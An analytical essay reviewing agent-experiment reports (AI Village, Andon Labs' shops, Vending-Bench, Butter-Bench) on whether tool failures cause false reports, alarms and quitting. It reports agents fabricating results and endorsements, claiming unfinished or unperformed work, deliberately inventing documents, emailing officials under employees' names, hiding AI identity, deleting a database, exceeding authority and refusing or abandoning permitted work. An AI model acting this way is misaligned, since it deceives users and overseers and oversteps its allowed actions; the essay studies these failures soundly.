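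*A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs* (Kirgis, 2025) describes a task in which DeepSeek V3 had to reproduce a paper's results. This involved rendering an RMarkdown file, which mixes text with code and shows the results only when the code runs. When the file would not render, DeepSeek answered with a hard-coded value, which it had written in directly instead of computing.

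Gemini CLI may not have detected the failure, whereas DeepSeek had tried to render the file and got no result, so a clearer error message would probably not have changed much. The setting also encouraged an answer, because a made-up number might be correct, while an honest statement that the file would not render would score nothing. Kirgis classes the case as a shortcut, alongside a run in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet came across the benchmark's data in a web search and found the answer there, which did not require a tool to fail.

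This is one of 2,184 runs that Kirgis's team analysed, and there is no count of similar ones. Agents have many opportunities for such substitutions, since their failures came mainly from errors in tool calls, answers in the wrong format and limits of their environment. They were nearly twice as likely to succeed when they could verify a candidate answer, though this may be partly because easy tasks are also easier to check. Giving an agent five more steps raised its chance of success by only 3%.

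### Work that nobody tested

In the summer of 2025 the Village's agents designed a benchmark and tried to complete its tasks. Claude Opus 4 worked through them very fast, but Tekofsky found that it often wrote descriptions of documents instead of the documents themselves, or built web pages that did nothing. It made a perfunctory attempt to test one page, gave up, and reported success along with some features that did not exist. Tekofsky also says it claimed to have completed over 50 of the benchmark's tests when it had done only a fraction of them.

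Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported that it had successfully programmed a controller for wheeled robots, though it had run no tests and had no robot. It had also reported sending outreach emails and setting up Instagram and Google landing pages for its merchandise shop, until a fan emailed to say that none of this had happened. Claude Opus 4.1 later claimed to be winning at mahjong without having matched a single piece.

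These cases have less to do with broken tools. Opus 4 had a test available and abandoned it. Sonnet had no way to test the controller, but it could easily have said so. The model doesn't always overreport, however. When the agents played games, Sonnet 3.7 noticed that it was making no progress.

### A real reply that Claude Opus 4.5 disowned

An agent can also be too quick to conclude that it has failed. On 27 November 2025, the Village's agents were looking for tasks they had wrongly reported as complete, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already counted three that day.

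A Substack subscriber had asked in a comment whether a chatbot trained to follow instructions was too gullible for long tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, which had joined the Village two days earlier, answered the comment and reported its reply at 10:46 that day. Sonnet searched for the comment on the wrong newsletter and, at 10:54, announced a "FOURTH FALSE COMPLETION".

Opus found the flaw in this almost immediately. At 10:58 it noted that the comment would have been on its own post, not Sonnet's, which was a sufficient explanation. But it had already begun to doubt itself, and when it saw an empty reply box behind the comment icon, it concluded that it had imagined its reply.

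Substack opened the same empty box whether or not Opus had replied, so seeing it should not have changed Opus's estimate of the odds that it had. The "1" beside the icon suggested that Opus had replied, since it probably counted the reply Opus thought it had never written.

Opus soon posted a second reply and then saw both on the post's main page. It still published a new post, "The Gullibility Problem", in which it repeated that it had hallucinated the first reply, though it added that an earlier version of itself had in fact replied 34 minutes earlier. A reader commented that there had been no hallucination. At 12:01, an hour after the first false alarm, Opus corrected the record with the other agents. It had notes about the first reply but no memory of writing it, and it had trusted a confident colleague over the notes.

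A false report of failure can also do damage. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's production database and told him that it could not be restored. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse into why developers are still wary of AI coding assistants* reports that the restore function worked. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he would have given up on data he could still recover.

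A general warning to be cautious can therefore reduce false claims of success but make agents withhold answers they could have given. Kapoor and colleagues saw this in AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks whose prompt tells agents not to guess. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the information it needed but declined to answer because it was not sure the information was sufficient. To reduce both kinds of error, an agent needs a check whose result depends on whether the action worked, such as opening the post's main page.

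### What the agents' reasoning shows about intent

Many models write out some reasoning before they act, and the Village displays it to viewers. In November 2025 Tekofsky wrote that the staff had run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours and had seen plenty of self-serving falsehoods, but had not noticed a case in which an agent stated in its reasoning that it intended to lie and then did so.

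The staff then did a more thorough search, reviewing 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning. Tekofsky reports that they found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intent to fabricate information and then did so, for instance by reporting fake web addresses or actions it had never taken.

These findings are compatible. Sixty-four in 109,000 is about one in 1,700, so someone who watches the Village without searching for such cases could easily miss them all. The share of false claims that are deliberate can't be calculated from this rate, because most of the summaries presumably came from ordinary work with no false claim in it, and the number of false claims is unknown.

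When a summary of the agent's reasoning contains a plan to make up a web address and a made-up address follows, that is good evidence that the agent did not just misread a page. The absence of a plan is much weaker evidence of an honest mistake, because the summary shortens the reasoning and may leave the plan out. The full reasoning may not contain it either, since a model can output a false claim without first writing that it is false. So 64 is probably closer to a minimum than to an estimate, unless the reviewers mistook harmless remarks for plans.

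Fabrication is also different from deception. When o3 labelled its invented data "synthetic", it disclosed that the data was not real, so nobody would be misled until the label disappeared.

Some cases fit neither description. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up user numbers for a puzzle game that the agents were promoting. Its reasoning at that point was "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance", which explains the purpose of the numbers but contains no admission that they were false and no sign that Sonnet had got them from a source.

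The reason for a false report makes little difference to someone who relies on it, but it matters to whoever has to fix the agent. A clearer page would help an agent that misread the page, but not one that had decided to make up an address.

### Three hundred emails and no broken tool

The cases do not show that failing tools are the main cause of false claims, or that repairing the tools would prevent most of them.

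| False claim | What came before it | Would working tools have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| o3's made-up Twitter account | o3 got stuck while signing up | Probably |
| o3's list of 93 contacts | No recorded failure | No sign of it |
| Gemini CLI's moved files | Possibly a failed command | Perhaps, and so would a check |
| Ash's deleted secret | No tool for deleting email | Probably |
| DeepSeek V3's hard-coded value | A file that would not render | Probably, in that run |
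| Claude Opus 4's finished web page | A test it abandoned | Unclear |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet's robot controller | No robot to test it on | No, but a robot might have |

The Village's outreach emails are a better test, because there were many of them and the email tool worked. Over two weeks in the autumn of 2025, four Claude agents (Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 3.7 and Haiku 4.5) tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Tekofsky found that most contained false statements. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

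The first batch promoted an online tool that helps people find out which benefits they can claim. One charity, Heifer International, replied, and two of its representatives separately and clearly turned the agents down. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed the charity had reviewed the tool, and told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" it and that this was "social proof".

The claim grew over dozens of emails. Sonnet wrote that Heifer had found the tool valuable and had tested how fast it loaded, although o3 had run the speed test. Haiku wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool. Opus had read its own rejection correctly, but its emails eventually described the tool as validated by Heifer and "deploying globally". Its memory contained both the rejection and Sonnet's claim of social proof, and its reasoning showed no sign that it had noticed the conflict.

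In the second batch of emails, which promoted a daily puzzle game, the agents made false claims even though there was no rejection for them to cover up or for Sonnet 4.5 to misread. Haiku claimed that major healthcare organisations across the country had deployed the game, Opus claimed that many teachers were using it, and Sonnet 3.7 supplied testimonials from teachers who did not exist. The agents mostly began with accurate emails and started to invent things after five or ten. This may be because the earlier emails stayed in the model's input, so each exaggeration became the starting point for the next, but Tekofsky did not test this.

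The emails show that agents make many false claims when their tools are working. Tool failures could still make such claims more common. Finding out requires giving the same agent the same task with a working tool and with a broken one.

The differences between the agents do not suggest a strong link between tool trouble and false claims either. Gemini 2.5 Pro had spent months complaining about broken buttons and, by its own account, had more trouble with its computer than anyone else in the Village. Yet all seven of the outreach emails it wrote were truthful. That is a small sample, but GPT-5 also sent only seven and made up endorsements in them.

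## What do the AI-run shops show about payments, purchases and identity checks?

A false claim in the AI Village mostly wastes other agents' time. In Andon Labs' shops, an agent handles customers' money and depends on payment services, suppliers and human staff, so more can go wrong and people have more reason to notice when it does. If failing platforms often caused false reports and alarms, the shops should have produced clear examples by now.

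The AI-run shops have produced hardly any evidence of how agents respond when payments, purchases or identity checks fail. Most of the well-known episodes did not follow a recorded fault. In several, the agent lacked a tool rather than having a broken one. A broken tool can mislead an agent about what happened, but an agent without an email tool can see from its list of tools that it can't send email.

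### Claudius, Sarah and the blue blazer

Claudius made up the Venmo account in the first month or so of its shop, the period Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes. The shop did take payments through Venmo, a US payment app. Anthropic classes the invented account as a hallucination and mentions no trouble with the app. An outage would stop payments but give the agent no reason to change the account's name, so forgetting is a better explanation. Claudius relied on its notes, and Anthropic calls memory a substantial challenge in this phase. Claudius may have invented a name because the real one was missing from the notes or because it didn't look it up. This is a guess, since Anthropic does not quote the notes.

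Claudius's email tool could not send real email, but it worked for ordinary business. Claudius used it to request restocking from Andon Labs and to write to wholesalers. Andon Labs was secretly playing the wholesalers, so its staff could read and act on all these messages. The tool presumably failed only when Claudius wrote to somebody else, as it did during one strange episode of the experiment.

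On 31 March 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee called Sarah, but no such employee existed. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to look for another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address, and in the morning it promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When Anthropic's staff objected that a language model can't wear clothes, Claudius became alarmed and tried to send many emails to the company's security team. Then it realised it was April Fool's Day. Its notes recorded a meeting in which security had explained that somebody had modified Claudius, as a joke, to believe it was a person. No such meeting took place, but Claudius went back to normal after telling the staff about it.

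The email tool may have contributed to how the episode ended. Claudius tried to alert security with a tool that could not deliver the message, so security had nothing to answer, and Claudius may have invented the meeting in place of a reply. This is speculation, and the undelivered email cannot explain how the episode began, because Claudius had invented Sarah the day before.

Anthropic writes that it does not understand what triggered the episode, but it notes that the set-up was somewhat deceptive. For example, Claudius had been told it was using email when it was using Slack, a workplace chat service. Discovering such a mismatch could make an agent distrust its surroundings, but Anthropic does not claim that this happened. Claudius made its threats after a person corrected it, and the account mentions no error message.

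Anthropic thinks that many of the shop's mistakes very likely came from too little scaffolding, and the remedies it lists are clearer prompts, better search and a system for tracking customers. But inadequate tools don't explain every mistake. Claudius had a working web search when it quoted prices for metal cubes without doing any research, and it sold the cubes at a loss.

### Half an hour without an answer

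Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) provides the best evidence from the shops that an obstacle can lead an agent to raise an alarm. In one deployment, two agents handled daily operations under a third, the "CEO", which ran on Claude Sonnet 4. Customers had asked for refunds, and the staff who issue them did not respond for a while. After noting that a task had been blocked for more than 30 minutes, the CEO agent declared a "nuclear payment apocalypse" in which the payment system was annihilated and the "empire" destroyed. It produced many passages like this, along with many notes and tasks that served no practical purpose.

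The delay was real, but people caused it, and nothing in the account indicates that the payment system had failed. To the agent, half an hour of silence could have meant that the staff were at dinner or that the request had got lost. One reminder to the staff and a message to the customers would have been enough in either case.

The delay probably affected what the agent wrote about more than how it wrote. Andon Labs reports that its agents' language grows more grandiose over time as they talk to themselves and each other. When a customer suggested stocking gym membership cards, the CEO agent announced an "empire transformation" worth $500 a month, even though nothing was blocked at the time. Still, the delay was partly responsible, because without the pending refunds the agent would have had no payment crisis to write about.

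Andon Labs also reports that, in extreme cases, the agents' sense of urgency becomes so strong that they stop using their tools efficiently. Alarms and tool trouble would then appear together in the logs even if the trouble had not caused the alarms.

An agent's own pricing, not a failing tool, caused an earlier alarm. The agent had sold expensive special orders for $1 each in a "Happy Hour", then calculated that it owed about $493,345 worth of goods against $40 of revenue. It rightly sent Andon Labs an "urgent financial alert" and asked whether to revise the orders.

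The report's false claims mostly involve tools or documents that did not exist. An Andon Labs employee, Axel, asked an agent running on GPT-5 how it was interacting with Amazon without a visible browser. The agent described a script that logged in to the company's account, filled the cart and stopped before the final click. It had no such script, and no purchase had failed before the exchange. When Axel asked for details, the agent gave a name, "amz_cart_stager", and a list of inputs. When he threatened to shut it down, it offered to stop filling carts in advance but never admitted that it could not fill them.

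Another agent, running on OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, was asked for the latest monthly safety inspection document, which did not exist. In its reasoning, the agent noted that it had no function for fetching documents and could not send email, then added, "But we can say we did." It replied with an invented link and invented findings, and claimed to have emailed the PDF. The agent already knew it did not have the document, so it is hard to blame its decision on missing information, although a working file search would have come back empty and might have prompted an honest answer.

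Andon Labs writes that in practically all the deception it found, an agent invented something to please a customer. It classifies most false statements about orders separately, as unintentional errors that agents correct when challenged.

The report identifies one defect in the shop software. The Slack integration showed agents only a user's name, so they could not tell apart two people with the same name. As a result, an agent mistook an impostor for an Andon Labs employee and agreed to resell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went through, because a person still had to make the final purchase. The defect led the agent to trust the wrong person, but it did not lead to a false report of success, an alarm or an abandoned task.

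### What compulsory checks changed

Claudius's business improved in the second phase, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) credits several changes, including better research tools and a requirement to use them. Claudius used to answer product requests with a low price and an optimistic delivery time, until Anthropic changed its prompt to make it check both first. Prices rose and delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic counts this requirement among its most effective changes.

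This is good evidence that agents make fewer unfounded claims when they have to check, but it shows little about failing tools, because the earlier estimates were wrong even though no tool had failed. The rule's own effect is also hard to isolate, because Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, rewrote the instructions and kept changing the set-up throughout. The inventory system also began to show what Claudius had paid for each item, which by itself should have prevented some sales at a loss.

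Payment links let Claudius collect money before it ordered anything. Anthropic said they were meant to protect it from customers who did not pay. If the software fills in the destination, a link might also prevent a repeat of the Venmo mistake, because the model would no longer have to remember an account name.

Supervision by another agent helped less. Anthropic gave Claudius a boss called Seymour Cash, based on the same model, to enforce financial discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. The two agents sometimes talked all night. In one exchange, after nearly 13 hours, they celebrated "eternal transcendence" and a business spanning four continents. Their tone was much like that of the payment crisis, although this time the business was supposedly doing well.

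Claudius also overreached when it faced no technical obstacle. When an employee reported thefts from the fridge, it proposed demanding payment from the unidentified thieves and tried to recruit the employee as a security officer for $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the offer was below California's minimum wage.

### A painter in Afghanistan

Luna, the agent at Andon Market in San Francisco, tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan, probably because of a country menu on Taskrabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. Afghanistan comes first in most alphabetical lists of countries, so Luna may have left a default in place or clicked on the wrong line. A platform fault is equally plausible, since the menu may have ignored a correct choice. Either way, Luna could have caught the mistake by checking the selected country before continuing.

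Luna made its false statements to NBC News in April 2026 in conversation, where no website was involved. Its conduct towards job applicants did not result from a fault either. According to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' launch post, Luna chose not to tell some candidates that it was an AI when it judged that disclosure would hurt its chances of hiring them.

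The shops offer one account of a tool that actually broke. When the checkout tool failed, the agent Luna reportedly asked its human Board for help. Luna's post for Andon Market also lists missing capabilities and uncertainty about strategy as reasons to ask the Board.

### Emergencies in Stockholm

The Stockholm café opened in April 2026, with Mona, an agent then running on Google's Gemini, in charge of everything except making and serving the coffee. Mona applied for an outdoor seating permit through the police's online service, which did not require BankID, an electronic identity that banks issue to individual people. The passage of Andon Labs' account that Willison quotes mentions no other encounter with BankID, although Sweden seems a likely place for an agent to run into identity checks because many services there require it. The police sent back Mona's first application for revision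 because it included a made-up sketch of a street Mona had never seen. The application eventually succeeded.

Mona emailed the alcohol licensing office under an employee's name. After being caught and told to stop, it did so again under a different colleague's name. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona expected officials to respond faster to a human name. Nextgov/FCW's *An AI opened a coffee shop in Stockholm and started hiring* (2026) reports that Mona thought they would take a person more seriously. This was an unauthorised workaround for an obstacle Mona expected, and neither article mentions one it had already met, such as a blocked login or an unanswered email.

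Mona also sent suppliers "EMERGENCY" emails after its own mistakes, often several to cancel or change one order. PYMNTS reports that Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to place expensive rush orders, one of which brought a barista in at 5 a.m. on his day off. It also placed ten orders with one supplier of disposables within 48 hours, wasting $106 on delivery fees.

Those ten orders are the café's most plausible example of a hidden platform fault, since an agent might have repeated an order if the supplier's website had not clearly confirmed it. But no account mentions a missing confirmation, and Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs offers a simpler explanation for Mona's excess purchases. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) quotes her as saying that once an old order drops out of the context window, Mona "completely forgets"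 it. Petersson was speculating, though she could look at the system.

Andon Labs later replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5 to compare how the two ran the business. In Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), the barista Kajetan Grzelczak recalls beating Mona at chess. In another memory failure, Mona quit after a few moves because it could not remember where the pieces were.

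Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reports that customers make fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of those days running the model costs at least as much as the café takes in. A café with so few customers would struggle even if every supplier's website worked, so its finances don't show whether its tools work.

### Fifteen bank accounts

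Andon Labs has since given newer models direct access to money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses. Every business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card and an account with the payment service Stripe. The agents could not ask people for help. All 15 businesses lost money.

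GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but ranked first, with an average loss of $89, including $65 spent on advertising. It refused to accept websites' terms of service, which must have kept it from using many services. A human owner would have accepted them or asked a lawyer, but Astra had nobody to ask. The refusal looks like a form of quitting, though it was deliberate and the sites were working normally. It also helped Astra's ranking, because doing little kept its losses small.

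### Why the record contains so few faults

The episodes differ in what evidence would change the verdict on them.

| Episode | Platform fault as the trigger | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Claudius's Venmo account | None recorded | The notes it had when it gave out the account |
| Sarah and the identity episode | Unknown | A full log from 31 March |
| The "payment apocalypse" | None recorded, but staff were slow to reply | The same agent with prompt replies |
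| The invented inspection document | Absent | Its reasoning already does |
| The painter in Afghanistan | Plausible | A screenshot of the menu before Luna continued |
| Luna's broken checkout tool | Documented by Luna | The tool's error log |
| Mona's emails in colleagues' names | None recorded | Its earlier correspondence with the office |
| Mona's ten orders in 48 hours | Plausible | The supplier's confirmation pages |

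If a published account doesn't mention a fault, that is only weak evidence that none occurred. Andon Labs' oversight agents read short stretches of messages and often cannot verify whether an agent is telling the truth. A second review covers longer histories, but the published examples leave out some messages for clarity. Journalists are also more likely to report an unusual purchase, such as 120 eggs, than an error code.

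If platform faults set off half of all such episodes but published accounts mentioned only one fault in ten, each episode would have a 5% chance of having a recorded fault. Ten independent episodes would then include no recorded faults about 60% of the time. If the accounts mentioned every fault, that chance would be about one in a thousand. These rates are invented, but they show that the chance of finding no recorded faults depends heavily on whether anyone was looking for them.

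The stronger evidence against website or tool failure as the main cause comes from episodes where the reason is known. Mona wanted a faster answer from officials, and the agent with the inspection document wrote that it could claim to have sent an email. An unrecorded outage would add little to either explanation. Forgetting is a good but unproven explanation for the Venmo account and the surplus orders.

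The shops therefore give little support to the idea that broken platforms cause false reports, and none of the recorded cases of quitting followed a fault. There is somewhat more support for the idea that broken platforms cause alarms, because the payment crisis began with an unanswered request. Andon Labs could easily test this by answering refund requests at once in some deployments and after an hour in others.

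## When do agents quit, and when do they raise an alarm?

The AI Village and two of Andon Labs' tests offer better examples of agents quitting or raising an alarm than the company's shops do, because their logs contain what an agent saw before it gave up or called for help. In most of these examples, the agent mistook a temporary or trivial problem for a disaster. The clearest exception is a robot whose charging dock really had stopped working.

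### Leaving a tournament and a winning game

On the last day of a chess tournament that the Village's agents had organised, Gemini 2.5 Pro asked the help desk for assistance with "game-breaking bugs" that kept it from taking part. The staff replied that, with so little time left, it could do its best with workarounds. According to Kozobarich and Horwitz, Gemini complained that the staff were dismissing its report, called their behaviour "deeply disappointing" and decided that withdrawing was the only logical choice. It then made itself the tournament's historian and watched the other agents continue to struggle.

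Writing to the help desk was reasonable, but the reply left Gemini free to play in any way that worked. The others were still playing, so the tournament cannot have been completely broken. Kozobarich and Horwitz do not say what caused these bugs, but misclicks are the likely cause given Gemini's history.

Tekofsky describes a stranger case, in which Gemini quit an idle game, a kind that largely plays itself while the player collects the rewards, even though it was doing extremely well. It gave up because the page did not scroll when it expected it to, but there was nothing more to scroll to. The mistake is understandable, because a frozen page and a page with no more content look alike in a screenshot. But Gemini had been doing well without scrolling, so it should have considered whether the failure mattered before looking for the cause.

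Gemini also quit by waiting. AI Digest's profile *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, updated in November 2026, reports that Gemini posted near-identical "I will wait" messages hundreds of times when something blocked it. In one, it wrote that it was in a loop and that "the only way out is to act, not talk", then said it would wait. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the profile, which carries a warning about inaccuracies, so the count may be off. But Kozobarich and Horwitz also quote Gemini on the "compulsion" that kept it repeating a chat message, so the loops themselves are not in doubt. Hundreds of messages are a small share of the roughly 43,000 that the profile credits to Gemini.

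Waiting makes sense when an agent has reason to expect a change, such as the end of a rate limit. An agent that waits without such a reason has quit, even if it keeps posting.

Gemini may have reported some problems as bugs even though it had identified them as its own misclicks. Kozobarich and Horwitz noticed that its displayed reasoning often treated problems as misclicks while its chat messages kept blaming the platform. They also suspect that the displayed reasoning is a summary written by a smaller model with a breezy style of its own. That would explain the difference in tone, but it would explain the difference in diagnosis only if the smaller model was guessing at the cause.

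### How the other agents stopped trying

Gemini's reports did more damage by influencing other agents than by affecting its own work. Kozobarich and Horwitz watched the Claude agents, usually the steadiest in the Village, gradually accept that the environment was broken and stop attempting tasks they could do. They call this learned helplessness, the psychological term for giving up after repeated failures even when success has become possible. The Claude agents, however, gave up because they believed Gemini's reports, without having failed repeatedly themselves.

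The false belief probably spreads like this. Gemini misses a button and posts a report under an impressive name, such as "The Phantom Edit Desynchronization". The other agents receive the report as input and perhaps save it in their notes. When a Claude agent's edit is slow to appear, it uses the report to explain the delay and posts a confirmation. A third agent reads both messages and skips the task, although only a successful attempt could have corrected the belief.

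Such confirmations can be misleading. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an agent misses a working button 30% of the time and that the button initially has a 5% chance of being broken. If three agents try it independently and all fail, the probability that it is broken rises to 66%. If one agent tries it and fails, and the other two repeat its report, the probability rises to only 15%, even though the chat contains three reports in both cases.

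The agents also found reasons to dismiss the people who could have corrected them. At times they believed that the staff were gaslighting them or committing a "blame the user" fallacy. Once they wrongly convinced each other that the staff had not spoken to them for two months. Kozobarich and Horwitz do not report how many tasks the agents abandoned, so the amount of work the Village lost this way is unknown.

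### Nine minutes in 2026

In 2025 the staff responded to Gemini's public plea for help by repairing its computer and talking to it. By 2026 Gemini had written a "Hostile Environment Manifesto", in which it claimed to have proof of a "hostile, intelligent adversary operating through the system". AI Village recounts that this time the staff asked the other agents to help over chat and let them take over Gemini's computer if Gemini asked.

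The other agents did not coordinate their responses to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 were the first to suggest that it might be wrong, while Gemini 3.1 Pro took over its computer without being asked. Gemini 2.5 Pro thought it had spotted the adversary and decided to dismantle the firewall, which GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 strongly advised against. Claude Haiku 4.5 used therapeutic language, Claude Sonnet 4.6 told Gemini 2.5 Pro that the adversary was imaginary, and Gemini 3.5 Flash suggested playing a game. Opus 4.8 then noticed that they were ganging up on Gemini 2.5 Pro and proposed that everyone wait.

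Gemini was still going to prove its case with Firestarter, a network tool obsolete since 2005, but the others talked it out of that too. Nine minutes had passed by the time Gemini left the firewall alone and then concluded that everything actually worked.

The agents seem to have helped by getting Gemini to stop defending the machine, after which the machine's ordinary behaviour counted against the theory. That is a guess, because many agents were trying different things at once. It is also unclear why the group corrected Gemini in 2026 when an earlier group had adopted its beliefs. Newer models may be less credulous, but the staff had also told the 2026 group that Gemini needed help, which no one had told the Claudes in 2025.

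The staff found the full correction in Gemini's memory at the end of the day and again a week later, but AI Digest's profile says Gemini's retraction "didn't hold for long". The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The profile, which a language model wrote by summarising months of logs, doesn't say when the relapse happened or which belief returned. The staff's post also reports that "everything is now a bug" and that Gemini went straight back to struggling with the interface.

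So Gemini may have permanently stopped believing in an adversary but kept its habit of blaming the platform. The profile's later examples fit this. In November 2026, Gemini reported that a site's search and filters were "completely broken", then conceded that its testing had been flawed. Twice it panicked because it misread a list of its code repositories and thought they had all vanished. It suspected no adversary in any of these cases. The intervention got Gemini to accept the Village's goals again, although the staff thought it was no better at achieving them.

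### From a parcel due that afternoon to the FBI

The most complete record of an alarm comes from *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the simulated business with which Andon Labs began. Each agent received $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day. It had to find wholesalers, order from them by email and set prices, and it passed physical jobs, such as stocking the machine, to a second agent. Each tool call took five minutes to five hours of simulated time, and the agent could also skip to the next morning. It saw only the last 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of its history but could store unlimited notes.

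Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages, and its score was the cash and stock it ended with. One person with no prior knowledge of the task did it once, for five hours.

| Who ran the machine | Mean final worth | Worst run | Share of the run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 100% |
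| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 44% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 13% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 56% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the human on average, but it made money in only three of its five runs. In its shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, a supplier confirmed an order and gave an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, Sonnet assumed the goods had arrived and told the second agent to stock the machine. But deliveries could arrive later in the day, and the second agent reported an error because the items were not in the inventory.

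That error was explicit and accurate. Sonnet could have solved the problem by checking again later or waiting for the email announcing the delivery. But it also wrongly assumed that the business would fail after ten days without sales. The actual rule was ten days without paying the fee, and Sonnet had enough money for months of fees.

As this imaginary deadline approached, Sonnet searched for the emergency contacts of a support team that did not exist. It wrote to an "Executive Team" about an imminent collapse, and at message 245 it gave formal notice that it was closing the business. The simulation kept charging $2 a day. Sonnet reported the charges as unauthorised and then, at message 359, wrote a simulated email to the FBI about an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime".

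The scaffold kept sending a standard instruction to continue the mission. Sonnet refused, saying the business was dead and the matter was now one for the police. Its later replies cited federal law and then the laws of physics. It counted $24 as stolen, which equals twelve days' fees. The run ended at message 1,076 with an empty reply.

Sonnet raised an alarm and quit in the same run. Most of its steps make some sense given its first mistake. A business that can't get its goods may have to close, and a closed business shouldn't be paying fees. Sonnet never went back to the first error message to consider whether the parcel just hadn't arrived yet.

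Other models misread deliveries in the same way but reacted differently. In its worst run, o3-mini looked for someone who could fix the problem, then started writing its tool calls as ordinary text, which the scaffold could not run. It continued this way for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it had about half its money left.

Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the inventory once, before its order arrived, and decided that the supplier had cheated it. It wrote to the supplier every day, and its deadlines for legal action shrank from 30 days to one second. The goods had long since arrived by the time it was demanding $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50.

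One agent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, resumed its business more than 800 messages after giving up. It declared the business a failure at message 245 and later begged for something else to do. It then began to narrate itself in the third person, as a listless character who checks its inbox without hope. Around message 1,081 of the run, the character in this story rereads an old email and notices its date. The goods had arrived after the agent tried to stock them. The agent then restocked the machine and made some sales.

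Backlund and Petersson doubt that a full memory explains such breakdowns. Across nine models, they found a correlation of only 0.167 between the day an agent's memory filled up and the day its sales stopped. This figure depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 and would not have filled its memory until day 111. Without that model, the correlation in their data is 0.81. Even the higher correlation would not show that memory is the cause, because an agent that takes many actions a day both fills its memory and reaches the message limit in fewer simulated days. The Haiku runs are better evidence for their view, because Haiku stopped selling on day 8 on average, more than three weeks before its memory was full.

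Pressure does not explain everything either. When the researchers removed the daily fee, GPT-4o mini sold no more than before. It seemed to get stuck in loops of skipping to the next day, even though nothing was threatening its business.

### The robot that could not dock

In the robot's case, the fault was real. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot with a camera and a tray but no arms, and asked them to bring people butter in an office. The models chose actions such as driving, taking a photograph or sending a message. Each model attempted each of six tasks five times, and three people steered the robot with the same tools for comparison. The people averaged 95%, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 40%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 at 37% and GPT-5 at 30%.

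The breakdown happened before any of this, during early development. The battery was running out, the charging dock had malfunctioned, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 had been told to redock. On its first attempt, it confirmed that the robot was not docked, sent the docking command and got a timeout. It then checked the battery, which was at 19% and not charging. It reported all this accurately, suggested that somebody might have to move the robot, and asked whether to try again.

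The reply repeated the original instruction word for word. After the second timeout, Sonnet recommended that a person look for obstacles and check the dock's power supply, and asked again. It got the same instruction. By what it counted as the twenty-first loop, it was writing mock crash reports and announced that the system had "achieved consciousness and chosen chaos". It then wrote a therapy session for the robot and a musical about docking, with invented reviews.

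Each of these passages still ended by asking technical support for an exorcism, a therapist or a stage manager. Sonnet asked for help throughout, but after the first few rounds nobody could have told from its messages what it needed. It may also have stopped checking the robot. The voltage and current in the musical match the readings from the second attempt to two decimal places, even though the battery was losing charge. This suggests that either the attempts came very quickly or Sonnet was copying old numbers.

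The failure was real and persistent, but it occurred alongside unanswered questions and a repeated instruction, so we can't separate their effects using the published trace. If a person had replied after the second timeout, Sonnet would at least have had something new to respond to.

The researchers could not reproduce the breakdown in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 did little more than use more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt to charge. They then designed a stress test based on the incident, in which the battery ran low and they led the model to believe that the charger was broken. They offered to fix the charger if the robot did something improper, such as sending a picture of a confidential document on an unattended laptop.

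Claude Opus 4.1 sent the picture, though it may not have understood that the document was confidential, since it described the screen as an email inbox. GPT-5 declined to share the text but then gave the laptop's exact location to a person who offered to come and close it. Sharrock and colleagues report no matching trials with a full battery, so the models might have done the same without any stress. The test is therefore better evidence of how well the models recognise confidential material than of how a failing charger affects their behaviour.

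### When asking for help was right

Sonnet's first two requests at the dock are the best in these records. A robot without arms can't restore power to a dock or clear an obstacle, and Sonnet named the error and said what a person should check. In Vending-Bench, nobody needed to do anything, and checking the inventory again was more useful than writing to executives. Gemini was right to ask about the chess tournament once, but it should have gone back to the game after getting an answer.

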